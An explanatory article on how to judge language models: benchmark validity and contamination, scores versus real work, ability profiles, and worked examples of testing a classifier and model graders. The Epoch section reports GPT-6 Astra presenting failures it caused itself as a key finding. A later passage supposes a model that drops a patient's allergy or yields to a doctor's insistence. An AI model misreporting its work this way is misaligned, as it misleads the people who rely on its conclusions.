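Buyers can quickly judge a model by looking up its scores on benchmarks, which are published sets of test items with a fixed scoring rule, or by trying it on a few questions of their own. Suppose a law firm wants software to check leases and finds a model that scores 90% on a benchmark of legal reasoning. To conclude that the model can check leases, the firm has to make three assumptions, any of which can be false: that the score reflects an ability to reason about law, that this ability extends to the firm's own leases, and that the model will use it when a solicitor types a hurried request.

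### From a score to an ability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) examined the construct validity of language model benchmarks.

The review started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, cut these to 522. Twenty-nine experts then selected the 445 articles that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each article, a reviewer answered 21 questions about the ability being tested, the test items, the scoring and the makers' claims.

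| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Used invented tasks, at least in part | 40.7% |
| Chose items at random from a defined range, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Scored by exact match with a stored answer, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
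| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Of the definitions given, 47.8% were contested. Researchers disagree, for example, about what "harmlessness" means. Including the benchmarks with no definition, about 59% of all the benchmarks lacked an agreed definition of what they measured.

The choice of questions can also distort a score. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A high score doesn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which may appear in real work such as processing invoices. Some benchmarks also test an extra skill by accident. About a fifth require answers in a structured format, so a model that knows the answer can still lose the point by getting the format wrong.

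The lack of statistical tests matters most when a buyer compares two models with similar scores. Suppose one model gets 160 of 200 items right and another gets 168. Only one of them is right on 40 of the items, the second model on 24 and the first on 16. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about 27% of the time, so the lead of four percentage points is weak evidence that the second model is better.

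Bean and colleagues examine in detail GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of school mathematics word problems, such as how much change a shopper receives. Its makers wrote new problems, had people check them and reported results over several runs. Bean and colleagues judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems. They are less satisfied with it as a measure of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. The law firm's first assumption can fail in the same way if the test of "legal reasoning" consists of multiple-choice questions from a bar exam.

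The review's percentages are approximate, because agreement between two reviewers coding the same article averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, including some that buyers see most often. And a benchmark may be valid even if its makers never defended its validity. Still, the review shows that buyers can't assume someone has checked whether a benchmark is valid.

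### Test items in the training data

A benchmark is contaminated when its test items or their answers are in a model's training data. Developers collect much of their training text from the web, where people publish benchmarks and discuss solutions. Bean and colleagues think contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith.

A benchmark score can mislead when a model has memorised some of the answers. Suppose a model can solve 70% of a benchmark's items without having seen them, and has also memorised the answers to a random 30%. It gets the memorised items right and solves 70% of the rest, for a score of 79%. A second model has seen none of the items and solves 75%. The first model ranks higher, even though the second is better at new problems.

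A benchmark can also lose its value without any leak. Developers who compete on it keep the training methods that raise their scores, and over the years those methods become tailored to its items. Bean and colleagues compare this to a classic beginner's mistake in machine learning, repeatedly tuning a system on the data meant for checking it.

Benchmark makers can defend their tests by keeping some items secret, generating new items for each test, or putting a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in the published files. Developers can then filter any page containing the string out of their training data, and other people can check whether a model has learned it.

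Someone who suspects contamination in an existing benchmark can alter its items. If a problem asks what Anna pays for 3 boxes at £12 each, the tester can ask what Tomasz pays for 4 boxes at £11 each. A model that multiplies to solve the first problem should also solve the second, but a model can't solve the second by repeating a memorised "36". In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the names and numbers in GSM8K problems in this way. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, lists this work among several studies in which seemingly meaningless changes shifted scores drastically. Bean and colleagues also report that models did significantly worse on new problems similar to GSM8K's, which they think likely indicates contamination.

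Those results concern older models, but newer ones can still fail on altered items. Sharma and Chopra found this in 2026 when they gave models the same programming problems and changed only the language of the answer.

A model may score lower on altered items for reasons other than having memorised the original answers. The new numbers may make the arithmetic harder, or the model may be sensitive to wording in general. For a buyer, the cause often matters less than the size of the drop, because a firm whose leases are worded differently from the benchmark's will get the lower performance either way. If there is no drop, the score probably reflects ability rather than memorisation, but the firm still doesn't know whether that ability extends to its leases.

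### From an ability to a job

Most benchmarks consist of items that a program can score, which rules out letters, summaries and much else that offices produce.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) examines whether automatic scoring makes models look more useful than they are. METR, which tests AI models, had estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could handle software tasks that take people about an hour. But in METR's randomised trial, developers were slower when they used AI, even though many of their tasks also took about an hour. METR suspected that automatic scoring explained part of the discrepancy, so it took 18 tasks from two software projects in the trial and compared automatic scoring of a model's work with review by hand.

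The research group Epoch AI has compared benchmark scores with real work for much newer models. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. Epoch also gives models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Graders apply the same list of requirements to a model's work as to an employee's (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could automate the task.

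In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on their successors and four other models. None of the six, including the two that topped Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

A score of 65% does not mean that a model saves 65% of the labour. Hong and colleagues point out that models may be meeting the easier requirements, and that a person still has to find and fix every fault. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, which would mislead anyone who read only its conclusions.

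Epoch's results are a useful warning about benchmark indexes, but a poor guide to which model another organisation should buy, because they come from one employer and a few task types. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt. If Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered, it is less surprising that no model meets the standard.

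Other tests based on professional work cover different jobs. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, though they called it bad at software engineering. They used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, and deliberately left out government and real estate. A town council choosing software for planning applications can't tell from this test or from Epoch's which model would suit it better.

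A similar difference appears within Epoch's index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 but trailed it on programming by 164 to 167. A software company choosing by overall score would have picked the model with the lower programming score.

A model's score also depends heavily on whether the test gives credit for partly finished work. The Remote Labor Index gives models whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human evaluators decide whether the result is at least as good as a paid professional's. This standard is much harsher than measuring the share of requirements met, because one serious fault can fail a whole project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a success rate of 15.8% for Claude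 Fable 5, the highest at the time, and 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8.

### What people conclude from a few answers

A buyer who distrusts benchmarks may prefer to try the model. When a colleague answers two hard tax questions well, it is reasonable to trust them with an easy one. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies what happens when people reason about language models in this way.

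Their argument begins with a difference between a benchmark and ordinary use. Everyone who takes a benchmark gets the same questions, but users decide which questions to give a model, and their choice depends on what they have seen it do. The accuracy they experience is

accuracy in use = sum over questions of h(question | model) × t(question)

Here h is the share of a user's questions that are of a given kind, and t is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. For a better model, t is 1 more often. But people who see its good answers may also start using it for questions it can't answer, which changes h.

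Vafa and colleagues give an example of two models that can both do arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user soon sees the first model's limits and asks it only for arithmetic, but trusts the second with all mathematics after seeing it solve a hard calculus problem.

Suppose this user has ten questions of each kind. The first model answers ten questions, all correctly. The second answers 30, 20 correctly and 10 incorrectly. If wrong answers do no harm, the second model is twice as useful. If each wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the first model scores 10 and the second −10, even though the second can answer everything the first can.

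Vafa and colleagues prove that, for any two such models, some pattern of use would cause a reversal like this, as long as neither model gets everything right or everything wrong. To find out how people actually generalise, they surveyed paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two well-known benchmarks, covering subjects from law to logic puzzles.

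For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, no participant changed their estimate. They inferred nothing about a model's ability in literature from a good answer about physics, for example. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used it to choose more of those pairs as the survey went on. They collected 18,972 examples. BERT predicted the changes better than larger and newer models did, so a fairly simple program can learn the pattern in how people generalise.

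The team then used these predictions to compare language models. When mistakes had minor consequences, larger models matched people's expectations better. When the consequences were serious, the trend reversed, and more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people would choose to give them. After a short interaction, people became overconfident about the largest models.

This last step relied on predicted beliefs, and nobody in the study handed real work to a model. Each survey question had a single correct answer, and participants judged unnamed, hypothetical models after seeing one response. Someone who uses the same tool every day for a year presumably learns more about its weak points. The finding applies best to a buyer who sees a few impressive answers in a half-hour demonstration and has to decide where else to trust the tool.

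Models released since 2024 are still uneven in ways that would surprise someone who judged them like a colleague. Fable 5.1 makes basic charts well enough that Epoch now partly automates making them. When Hong and colleagues asked it to design a graphic and gave it many examples of Epoch's style, it produced a cluttered graph that showed too much. An employee who reliably made good charts would probably have done better with the examples. This case shows that the mistake Vafa and colleagues described is still easy to make, though it doesn't measure how people generalise.

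### Matching the demands of a task to a model's abilities

An average score is little help to a buyer who wants to know whether a model will succeed on a particular lease. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, but that figure doesn't show how its chances differ between the easiest problem in the contest and the hardest. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict results on individual items by describing items and models on the same scales.

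They wrote 18 scales, each with descriptions and examples for levels from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover kinds of thinking, such as logical reasoning or working out what another person believes, and five cover branches of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual an item is and how much work it involves, which can make it harder without requiring more skill. A model that gets each simple sum right 95% of the time, for example, will get ten in a row right only 60% of the time, although no sum is harder than the others. A separate rating records how easily one could guess the answer, as in a multiple-choice question.

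The method has three steps. First, a language model rates the demands of every item. Zhou and colleagues collected 289,944 such ratings for 16,108 items from 63 tasks, and checked that ratings made this way agreed with people's. Second, the model under study attempts the items. For each of the 18 scales, the researchers plot the model's success against demand and derive an ability score from the curve. These scores form the model's ability profile. Third, the researchers compare the profile with the demands of a new item.

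Suppose a question about a lease requires level 3 in logical reasoning and level 4 in legal knowledge, and a model has abilities of 4 and 2. We can then predict that the model will fail because it lacks legal knowledge. The firm might then supply the relevant statute with the question instead of asking the model to reason for longer. For more exact predictions, Zhou and colleagues train a separate program on the demand ratings and the model's past results.

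When the method was applied to 15 language models from three families, knowledge scores depended mostly on model size. Reasoning models such as o1 did better at logical and quantitative reasoning and at understanding people's beliefs. This helps explain why first impressions mislead. A small reasoning model may solve a difficult puzzle but not know facts that most people who could solve it would know.

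The ratings also showed that many benchmarks lacked items at some levels of the ability their makers wanted to measure, or required other abilities as well. Bean and colleagues found similar faults using a quite different method, which was to have experts read the articles.

The program's predictions for single items were better than those of two alternatives, one based on numerical summaries of the text and one on a fine-tuned language model. Its advantage was largest on tasks and benchmarks it had not seen. This matters to a buyer because the program will not have seen the firm's leases either.

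Kearns, who also worked on the review of 445 benchmarks, estimates abilities from scores alone. Psychologists who study intelligence look for a few hidden abilities that explain why people who do well on one test also do well on others. This method is misleading for language models because larger models do better at nearly everything, so the main "ability" it finds is little more than size. Computer scientists instead predict new scores from summaries of old ones, but their method doesn't account for measurement error, so it also fits the quirks of particular benchmarks.

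Kearns combines the two methods in his structured capabilities model. A language model's size helps to predict its abilities, and those abilities predict its scores, with some allowance for error. Using results from a public ranking of open models, he found that, by standards that reward simplicity, this approach described the scores better than the psychologists' method. It also predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than the computer scientists' method.

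Kearns's approach can extract a more reliable estimate from many imperfect benchmarks, but it can't place the law firm's leases on a scale unless somebody has already scored several models on them. Zhou and colleagues can rate a lease directly from its text. Kearns also expects the errors of individual benchmarks to average out across enough benchmarks. That works only if the errors are unrelated, such as a wrong answer in one answer key. If all the mathematics benchmarks have leaked into the training data, they share the same error and their average will be too high.

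Neither method deals with the firm's third assumption, that the model will use an ability it has. An ability profile might correctly show that a model can find a patient's penicillin allergy in a set of notes, but it would not predict that the model leaves the allergy out of a summary or gives way when a doctor insists the patient has none. Zhou and colleagues suggest that others could add scales for such tendencies, but the 18 they tested measure only what a test item demands.

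### Benchmarks as a first filter

Benchmarks still have advantages over a private trial. Kearns notes that most are public, so others can repeat a test and check the result. They are also cheap for the buyer, because somebody else has already run them on dozens of models. Better scores also tend to go with greater usefulness. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, examined three benchmarks of digital work, including the Remote Labor Index, and expect progress on them to correlate with practical value. They add that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that a model could take over a whole profession.

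A benchmark can save a buyer work even if it only roughly predicts which tools are suitable. Suppose 20 tools are on the market and five of them can do a certain job. The buyer sets a minimum score on a related benchmark, and four of the five suitable tools pass, along with four of the 15 unsuitable ones. The buyer now has eight tools to try on real documents instead of 20, though the filter has removed one suitable tool. The share of suitable tools has risen from a quarter to only a half, so the buyer can't make the final choice from the benchmark alone.

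Benchmark scores are most useful for ruling out tools when the benchmark resembles the job. For lease checking, a score on long legal documents is more useful than an overall index, and a score on items published after the model was trained is more useful than one on items that have been online for years. A gap of a few points should not rule out a tool unless the test is large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

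A very low score on a closely related test is a good reason to drop a tool, provided it failed at the task itself. The buyer should look at a few wrong answers, where available, because a model that lost points for not following the required format may still be able to read a lease. Requiring a high minimum score can also waste money. Kan and colleagues observe that many tasks aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2, so the best tool for sorting incoming post may be well down the ranking.

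## Testing a tool on your own cases

A buyer who has shortlisted a few tools can try each one on documents from the job. This takes no programming and often only a few hundred cases. The order of the steps matters because anyone who has already seen a tool's answers can adjust the pass mark, the choice of cases or the correct answers to fit what the tool produced, often without noticing.

*TEL'M* (Cybenko, Ackerman and Lintilhac, 2024) divides testing a tool into five steps: choose the task, choose the properties that matter, decide how to measure each one, design the experiment, then run and analyse it. It also lists common faults in published tests, such as material unlike what the tool will receive in use, too few cases, no margin of error, and "correct" answers of unknown quality.

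An invented example shows how to avoid these faults. A charity receives messages from the public through its website and wants a language model to flag the urgent ones so staff can read them first.

### Writing down the task and the pass mark

The charity begins by writing down the inputs, the outputs and the consequences of each kind of error. The inputs are messages as people type them, including misspelt ones, ones in other languages and long ones that mention the danger only in the last line. The output is a label, either "urgent", meaning that someone may come to harm within a day, or "routine". If the tool misses an urgent message, a person in danger waits in the ordinary queue, whereas if it flags a routine message as urgent, a member of staff loses two minutes.

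Next, before anyone sees a result, the charity writes down a pass mark. The tool must catch at least 90% of urgent messages and flag no more than 5% of routine ones. Without a written standard, a catch rate of 70% can look like a promising start.

Preregistration means fixing the plan for a test before running it. For part of *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that check software for security flaws, the researchers chose the exact models, the data, the measures, the main statistical test and how to handle missing data before they ran any of the seven models. They made the plan public only after collecting the data, so outsiders have to trust them about its date. An office can avoid that doubt by emailing its plan to a colleague outside the project before testing.

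### Choosing and labelling the cases

The charity picks 400 messages at random from the past year so that the sample reflects ordinary traffic in every season. It adds a separate set of rare and awkward messages because a random sample contains few of them.

The charity reports the two sets separately because the share of a tool's flags that are correct depends on the proportion of messages that are urgent. If a tool catches 70% of urgent messages and wrongly flags 3.3% of routine ones, 95% of its flags would be correct in a sample that is half urgent, but only 70% would be correct in an inbox where one message in ten is urgent.

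The charity can also find urgent messages by searching its records for past emergencies. These messages are useful, but they won't include any that staff overlooked, and the tool may overlook the same kind.

Two or three people then label every message without seeing the tool's answer or one another's. *Trusting the Tool* used a labelling sheet that also left out which version of the experiment an answer came from and whether it was correct. Labellers were asked to enter a question mark when unsure.

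The raw rate of agreement between labellers can be misleading. If two volunteers each called a random tenth of the messages urgent, they would still agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A common measure called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two volunteers each call a tenth of the messages urgent, they would agree on 82% of all messages by chance. If they actually agree on 94%, their kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

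Disagreements often show that the definition needs revising. For example, one volunteer may count an eviction next week as urgent and another may not. The volunteers should discuss such cases until they agree, and keep them in the sample. If the charity drops every disputed message, its test will overstate how well any tool will work in use, because people will keep sending messages like these.

### Running the version that staff will use

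The test has to use the same model version, prompt and settings that the staff will use, since products built on the same model can differ greatly. Companies update and retire models, so the charity keeps its labelled messages and repeats the test after any change. This tests only the tool, and how staff respond to its flags needs a separate test.

People usually improve a prompt by trying it out, which requires messages separate from those in the final test. Suppose the charity tries ten prompts that would each catch 70% of urgent messages in the long run. On a sample with 40 urgent messages, their scores would differ by luck. If the prompts' errors were unrelated, the highest score would average about 81%, which is 11 points too high. The charity therefore develops its prompt on another hundred messages and runs the final version once on the 400.

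### Comparing the result with simple alternatives

Of the 400 messages, 40 are urgent. The model labels 376 (94%) correctly, but a program that labeled every message routine would get 360 (90%) right. A score means little without a baseline, which is the result of the best simple alternative. The table compares the model with three alternatives, including the keyword list the charity uses now. All the figures are invented.

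| Method | Right overall | Urgent messages caught | Routine messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 94% | 28 of 40 | 12 of 360 |
| Call everything routine | 90% | 0 of 40 | 0 of 360 |
| Call everything urgent | 10% | 40 of 40 | 360 of 360 |
| Keyword list | 88% | 24 of 40 | 32 of 360 |

The model fails because its catch rate is 28 out of 40, or 70%. It flags only 3.3% of routine messages, which meets the other requirement for passing.

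The method with the lowest accuracy may even be the best one. If a missed urgent message does as much harm as L needless flags, the model's errors do as much harm as 12L + 12 needless flags. Calling everything urgent, which means staff read every message promptly, produces 360 needless flags. The two methods do equal harm when L is 29. At two minutes a flag, 29 needless flags take about an hour of staff time. If the charity thinks missing an urgent message is worse than losing that hour, and it has the staff, it should have people read everything.

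The model caught four more urgent messages than the keyword list, but this is weak evidence that it is better at catching them. Suppose the model caught nine urgent messages that the list missed, and the list caught five that the model missed. Two equally good methods would differ by at least that much about 42% of the time. The model does flag clearly fewer routine messages.

Real models also fail by overusing the most common label. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) compared models' labels for Bengali social media posts with labels from people. The models often defaulted to "No" or "Neutral". On average, they missed 80% of the 46 posts that people had marked as hateful and 75% of the 35 marked as sarcastic. When such posts are rare, a model can miss most of them and still have high overall accuracy.

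### How certain the result is

A different sample of 40 urgent messages would have given a somewhat different catch rate. A 95% confidence interval shows how large this uncertainty is. Testers calculate it by a method that, over many samples, produces a range containing the true rate about 95% of the time. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples:

interval = [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

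Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The number of cases is 40, not 400, because only urgent messages can show how many urgent messages the tool catches. With p at 0.7, the formula gives

(0.748 ± 0.150) / 1.096 = 0.55 to 0.82

The true catch rate is therefore probably between 55% and 82%. Even the upper end is below 90%, so the failure is unlikely to be bad luck. A tool with a true rate of 90% would catch 28 or fewer out of 40 in less than one test in 2,000.

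A simpler formula found in many textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives nearly the same range here, but it is unreliable for very good tools. If a tool caught all 40 messages, this formula would give a margin of error of zero, while the Wilson interval would be 91% to 100%.

A sample of this size can more easily show that a tool is bad than that it is good. A tool that caught 36 of the 40 would score 90%, with an interval from 77% to 96%. If the charity wants the whole interval to lie above 90%, a tool must catch all 40 to pass. The charity should decide in advance whether the pass mark applies to the score or to the lower end of the interval. The lower end is the safer choice when a missed message may lead to a death.

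To work out how many urgent messages a more precise test needs, the charity can use

n = z² × p(1 − p) / d²

where d is the acceptable margin of error. To measure a catch rate of about 90% to within 5 points, it needs 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² = 138.3, so about 139 urgent messages. At one urgent message in ten, that means labelling about 1,390 messages picked at random. If the true rate is nearer 70%, as it seems to be for this tool, the charity needs 323 urgent messages for the same precision.

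Cybenko and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a more conservative formula that holds whatever the true rate is. It requires 738 cases for a margin of 5 points either way. A charity that can test only 40 cases can still learn a lot, as long as it reports the interval along with the score.

The interval accounts only for chance variation in which messages were sampled. It does not account for messages that volunteers mislabelled, or for a new campaign that brings in different kinds of messages.

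### Repeating runs and varying the wording

A model can give different answers to the same input, so one success or failure may be a fluke. For *Beyond One Output* (2026), Reif, Yang and colleagues interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models. One had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times to find rare behaviour. The paper also cites earlier research in which users stopped improving a prompt after it had worked once, or gave up on a promising one after a single failure.

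The charity can run each message five times and count how often the label changes. The repeats show how consistent the tool is, but they don't add cases. If the charity treated 40 urgent messages run five times as 200 messages, it would get an interval of 63% to 76%, which is much too narrow.

The wording of the instruction also affects accuracy. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tried several reasonable prompts for each of many labelling tasks and found that accuracy differed by more than ten percentage points, on average, between the best prompt and the worst. The charity should test a few rewordings with the same meaning and report the range of results, because staff may later tidy up the prompt without thinking of it as a change to the tool. The charity can also alter names or spelling in the messages where this shouldn't affect the label, as researchers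 have done with benchmark items.

### When another model can do the grading

Checking a label of "urgent" or "routine" against the volunteers' answer takes a second. Summaries and draft replies need careful reading, and 400 of them can take days. Many testers therefore have a second language model grade the outputs. This is reasonable if people have graded a sample of the same outputs and the grader's marks match theirs for each kind of error, not just overall. Testers should not tell the grader which tool produced which output. Answers to narrow questions, such as whether a summary mentions the patient's penicillin allergy, are also easier to verify than a mark out of ten for quality.

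As with the charity's urgent messages, high overall agreement can hide a large disagreement about a rare label. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026), a study of how advertising can steer AI agents, used Claude Haiku 4.5 to label the agents' reasoning. When Haiku labelled the same material twice, its labels matched more than 99% of the time. They also matched those of a second grader, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, about 95% to 98% of the time. But Haiku labelled the reasoning as robust in 10.6% of cases and Gemini in only 3.1%. The study's main conclusions were the same with either grader, but an estimate of how often agents reason robustly would have been more than three times as high with Haiku as with Gemini.

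A grader's errors do the most damage when they favour one tool. Suppose a charity is comparing two tools, and 90% of tool A's summaries are good, against 80% of tool B's. If the grader passes 95% of good summaries and 20% of bad ones, A scores 87.5% and B scores 80%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.5, but A still ranks first. Now suppose B's bad summaries are long and polished, so the grader passes 60% of them. B's score rises to 88%, slightly above A's, and the charity buys the worse tool.

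Some researchers also use models to decide the correct answers. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders* (2026), the best low-cost models matched the reference labels on roughly 97% to 99% of 1,000 social media posts about academic research, far more than the model behind early ChatGPT did. But the posts were artificial, and a post received a reference label only if GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all agreed on it. The author then checked the labels. Requiring agreement favours clear cases, so the result is weaker evidence about ambiguous messages from real people.

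### A test for replacing a human labeller

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a formal way to decide whether a model can take over labelling or grading from people. The tester compares the model with each person in turn, using the other people's labels as the standard, so nobody needs to know the correct answers.

1. At least three people label the same random sample, usually of 50 to 100 cases, and the model labels it too.
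2. The tester sets one person aside. For each case, the tester works out what share of the remaining people agree with the model, and what share agree with the person set aside.
3. The tester counts the share of cases in which the model did at least as well as that person, and the share in which the person did at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. The tester subtracts an allowance from the person's share, because people cost more than a model. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for casual online workers. The model wins if a statistical test shows that its share is higher than the person's reduced share.
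5. The tester repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three trained volunteers label 100 of the charity's messages. With one volunteer set aside, the model does better than that volunteer on 7 messages, worse on 12 and equally well on 81. The model's share is 88% and the volunteer's is 93%, a difference of 0.05, while the allowance is 0.15. The difference varies from message to message with a standard deviation of 0.435, so the test statistic is

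t = (0.05 − 0.15) / (0.435 / √100) = −2.3

If the model were really 15 points behind, a result this favourable would occur only about 1% of the time, so the model beats this volunteer. If it also beats one of the other two, it passes.

The model in this example did slightly worse than the volunteer and still won. A model that passes is good enough given its lower cost, but not necessarily as good as a person. The result depends heavily on the allowance. Above 0.3, almost every model that Calderon and colleagues examined passed on almost every dataset, and below 0.05 almost every one failed. A tester who sets the allowance after seeing the results can therefore decide whether the model passes.

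The basic version also has a serious weakness when one label is rare. Suppose three experts agree on all 100 messages, of which 10 are urgent. A program that labels every message routine ties with each expert on 90 messages and loses on 10. The difference is 0.10, well within the allowance of 0.2 for experts, so the program passes against all three.

Calderon and colleagues describe this problem in an appendix and propose weighting each case by the inverse of its label's frequency. The 10 urgent messages then count as much in total as the 90 routine ones. The difference rises to 0.5, and the program fails. This version is the better choice for anyone looking for rare cases.

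They tried the test with six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed. On images of skin lesions, the models passed when they judged colour but had trouble with asymmetry and irregular borders. The strongest models tested were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. Newer ones would probably pass more often, but an office still has to test each part of a job separately. It also has to choose competent labellers and report how well they agreed, because a model can pass easily against careless labellers.

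### Accurate labels and wrong conclusions

A model that labels most cases correctly can still mislead someone who uses its labels to compare groups. Suppose half of the charity's 400 messages came from the north and half from the south, with 20 urgent messages in each half. The model catches 18 of the 20 from the north but only 10 of the 20 from the south, where more people write in a second language. It wrongly flags six routine messages from each region. Its overall accuracy is still 94%, and it catches 28 urgent messages. But it flags 24 messages from the north and 16 from the south, so a manager who counted flags would conclude that urgent need is 50% higher in the north, when it is the same in both regions.

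Baumann and colleagues measured how often labels from language models lead to wrong conclusions in social science. They took 37 labelling tasks from published studies, on subjects such as political ideology and hate speech, and collected 13 million labels from 18 models. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis once with the human labels and again with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. They counted a conclusion based on a model's labels as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

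The best models gave wrong conclusions in about 31% of cases, which is the average of two error rates. GPT-4o's labels showed a difference between groups in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time, for a total error rate of 36%. The smallest models were wrong in about 50% of cases, little better than random labels at 53%.

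More accurate labels generally led to fewer wrong conclusions, but on one task, labels that scored 93% on a standard measure of accuracy still led to wrong conclusions half the time. How often human labellers agreed with each other didn't predict the risk of wrong conclusions. Baumann and colleagues also applied the replacement test to five of the tasks and found that a model could pass it and still produce unreliable conclusions.

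The study also showed how easily someone could cheat. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. Baumann and colleagues therefore want researchers to report every combination they tried.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, used a simulation to show why a labeller's accuracy does little to protect against a biased estimate. They created 10,000 artificial patient records in which a new drug increased the risk of a side effect, with a true effect of 1.0 on the scale they used. They then compared three simulated labellers. The first was right 85% of the time, made errors at random and produced an estimated effect of 0.62. The other two were right about 94% of the time, but their errors depended on whether the patient had taken the drug. Their estimates were 0.37 and 1.43, both further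 from the true effect than the first labeller's.

Yang and Wang found similar problems in real data. In a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 American pupils, the estimated effect was 0.44 when people marked the pupils' essays. When eight models marked them instead, every model's marks showed a benefit, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. In a study of Russian state television, whether officials seemed more likely to get credit for good news or blame for bad news depended on which model was used.

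### What human labels and corrections can do

A modest number of human labels helps. Using only 100 human labels and no model labels, Baumann and colleagues found false differences in about 10% of cases, compared with 30% to 40% when they simply mixed human and model labels. However, a small sample rarely shows any difference, real or false. Even random labels gave false differences in only 8% of cases, but they missed 93% of the real ones. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall rate of wrong conclusions fell to about 20%, which was better on average than any method that used a model.

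Statistical corrections combine the two sources. In the simplest form, people check a random sample of the cases that the model has labelled, and the analyst calculates

corrected share = model's share in all cases + (human share − model's share) in the checked sample

If the charity's volunteers check 200 messages from each region, the corrected share of urgent messages is 8% + (10% − 8%) = 10% in the south and 12% + (10% − 12%) = 10% in the north, so the false difference between the regions disappears.

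The corrected figures are still uncertain. If the model has labelled 10,000 messages from each region, the margin of error is about 3.9 points for the south and 2.8 for the north. The 200 human labels alone would give a margin of 4.2 points for either region, so the model's labels barely improve the estimate for the south, where it makes many errors.

Baumann and colleagues tested two corrections that are more elaborate. One of them reduced the rate of false differences to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrections also raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with uncorrected mixing. The right choice depends on which error would do more harm. A charity that may close its southern office because of the figures should use a correction or human labels alone. If it only wants hints about where to look, it may prefer the uncorrected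 labels and accept some false leads.

In *Language Model Hacking*, the computer scientist Dallas Card finds the study's overall result convincing but questions how it counts errors. The researchers treated human labels as correct, although a good model may be more reliable than some of the labelers. About half of the hypotheses were artificial, such as comparisons between texts that contain a certain word and texts that don't. The study also used a statistical significance threshold, so two nearly identical results could count as contradictory if they fell on opposite sides of it.

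The researchers' own checks partly support the last objection. When a model's conclusion differed from the human one, the two estimated effects were statistically distinguishable in only 58% to 66% of cases, so more than a third of the "wrong" conclusions may reflect chance. If only the distinguishable cases counted as errors, the error rate for the best models would be very roughly a fifth, which is still far too high for anyone who plans to act on a single result.

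Card was also surprised that the corrections did no better than human labels alone, since in theory they should. He describes a parallel study from Purdue University whose results also varied widely. That study concluded that one of the corrections needs about 800 to 1,000 human labels to be worthwhile. In both studies, then, a correction was no substitute for a good number of human labels, though the reason is unclear.

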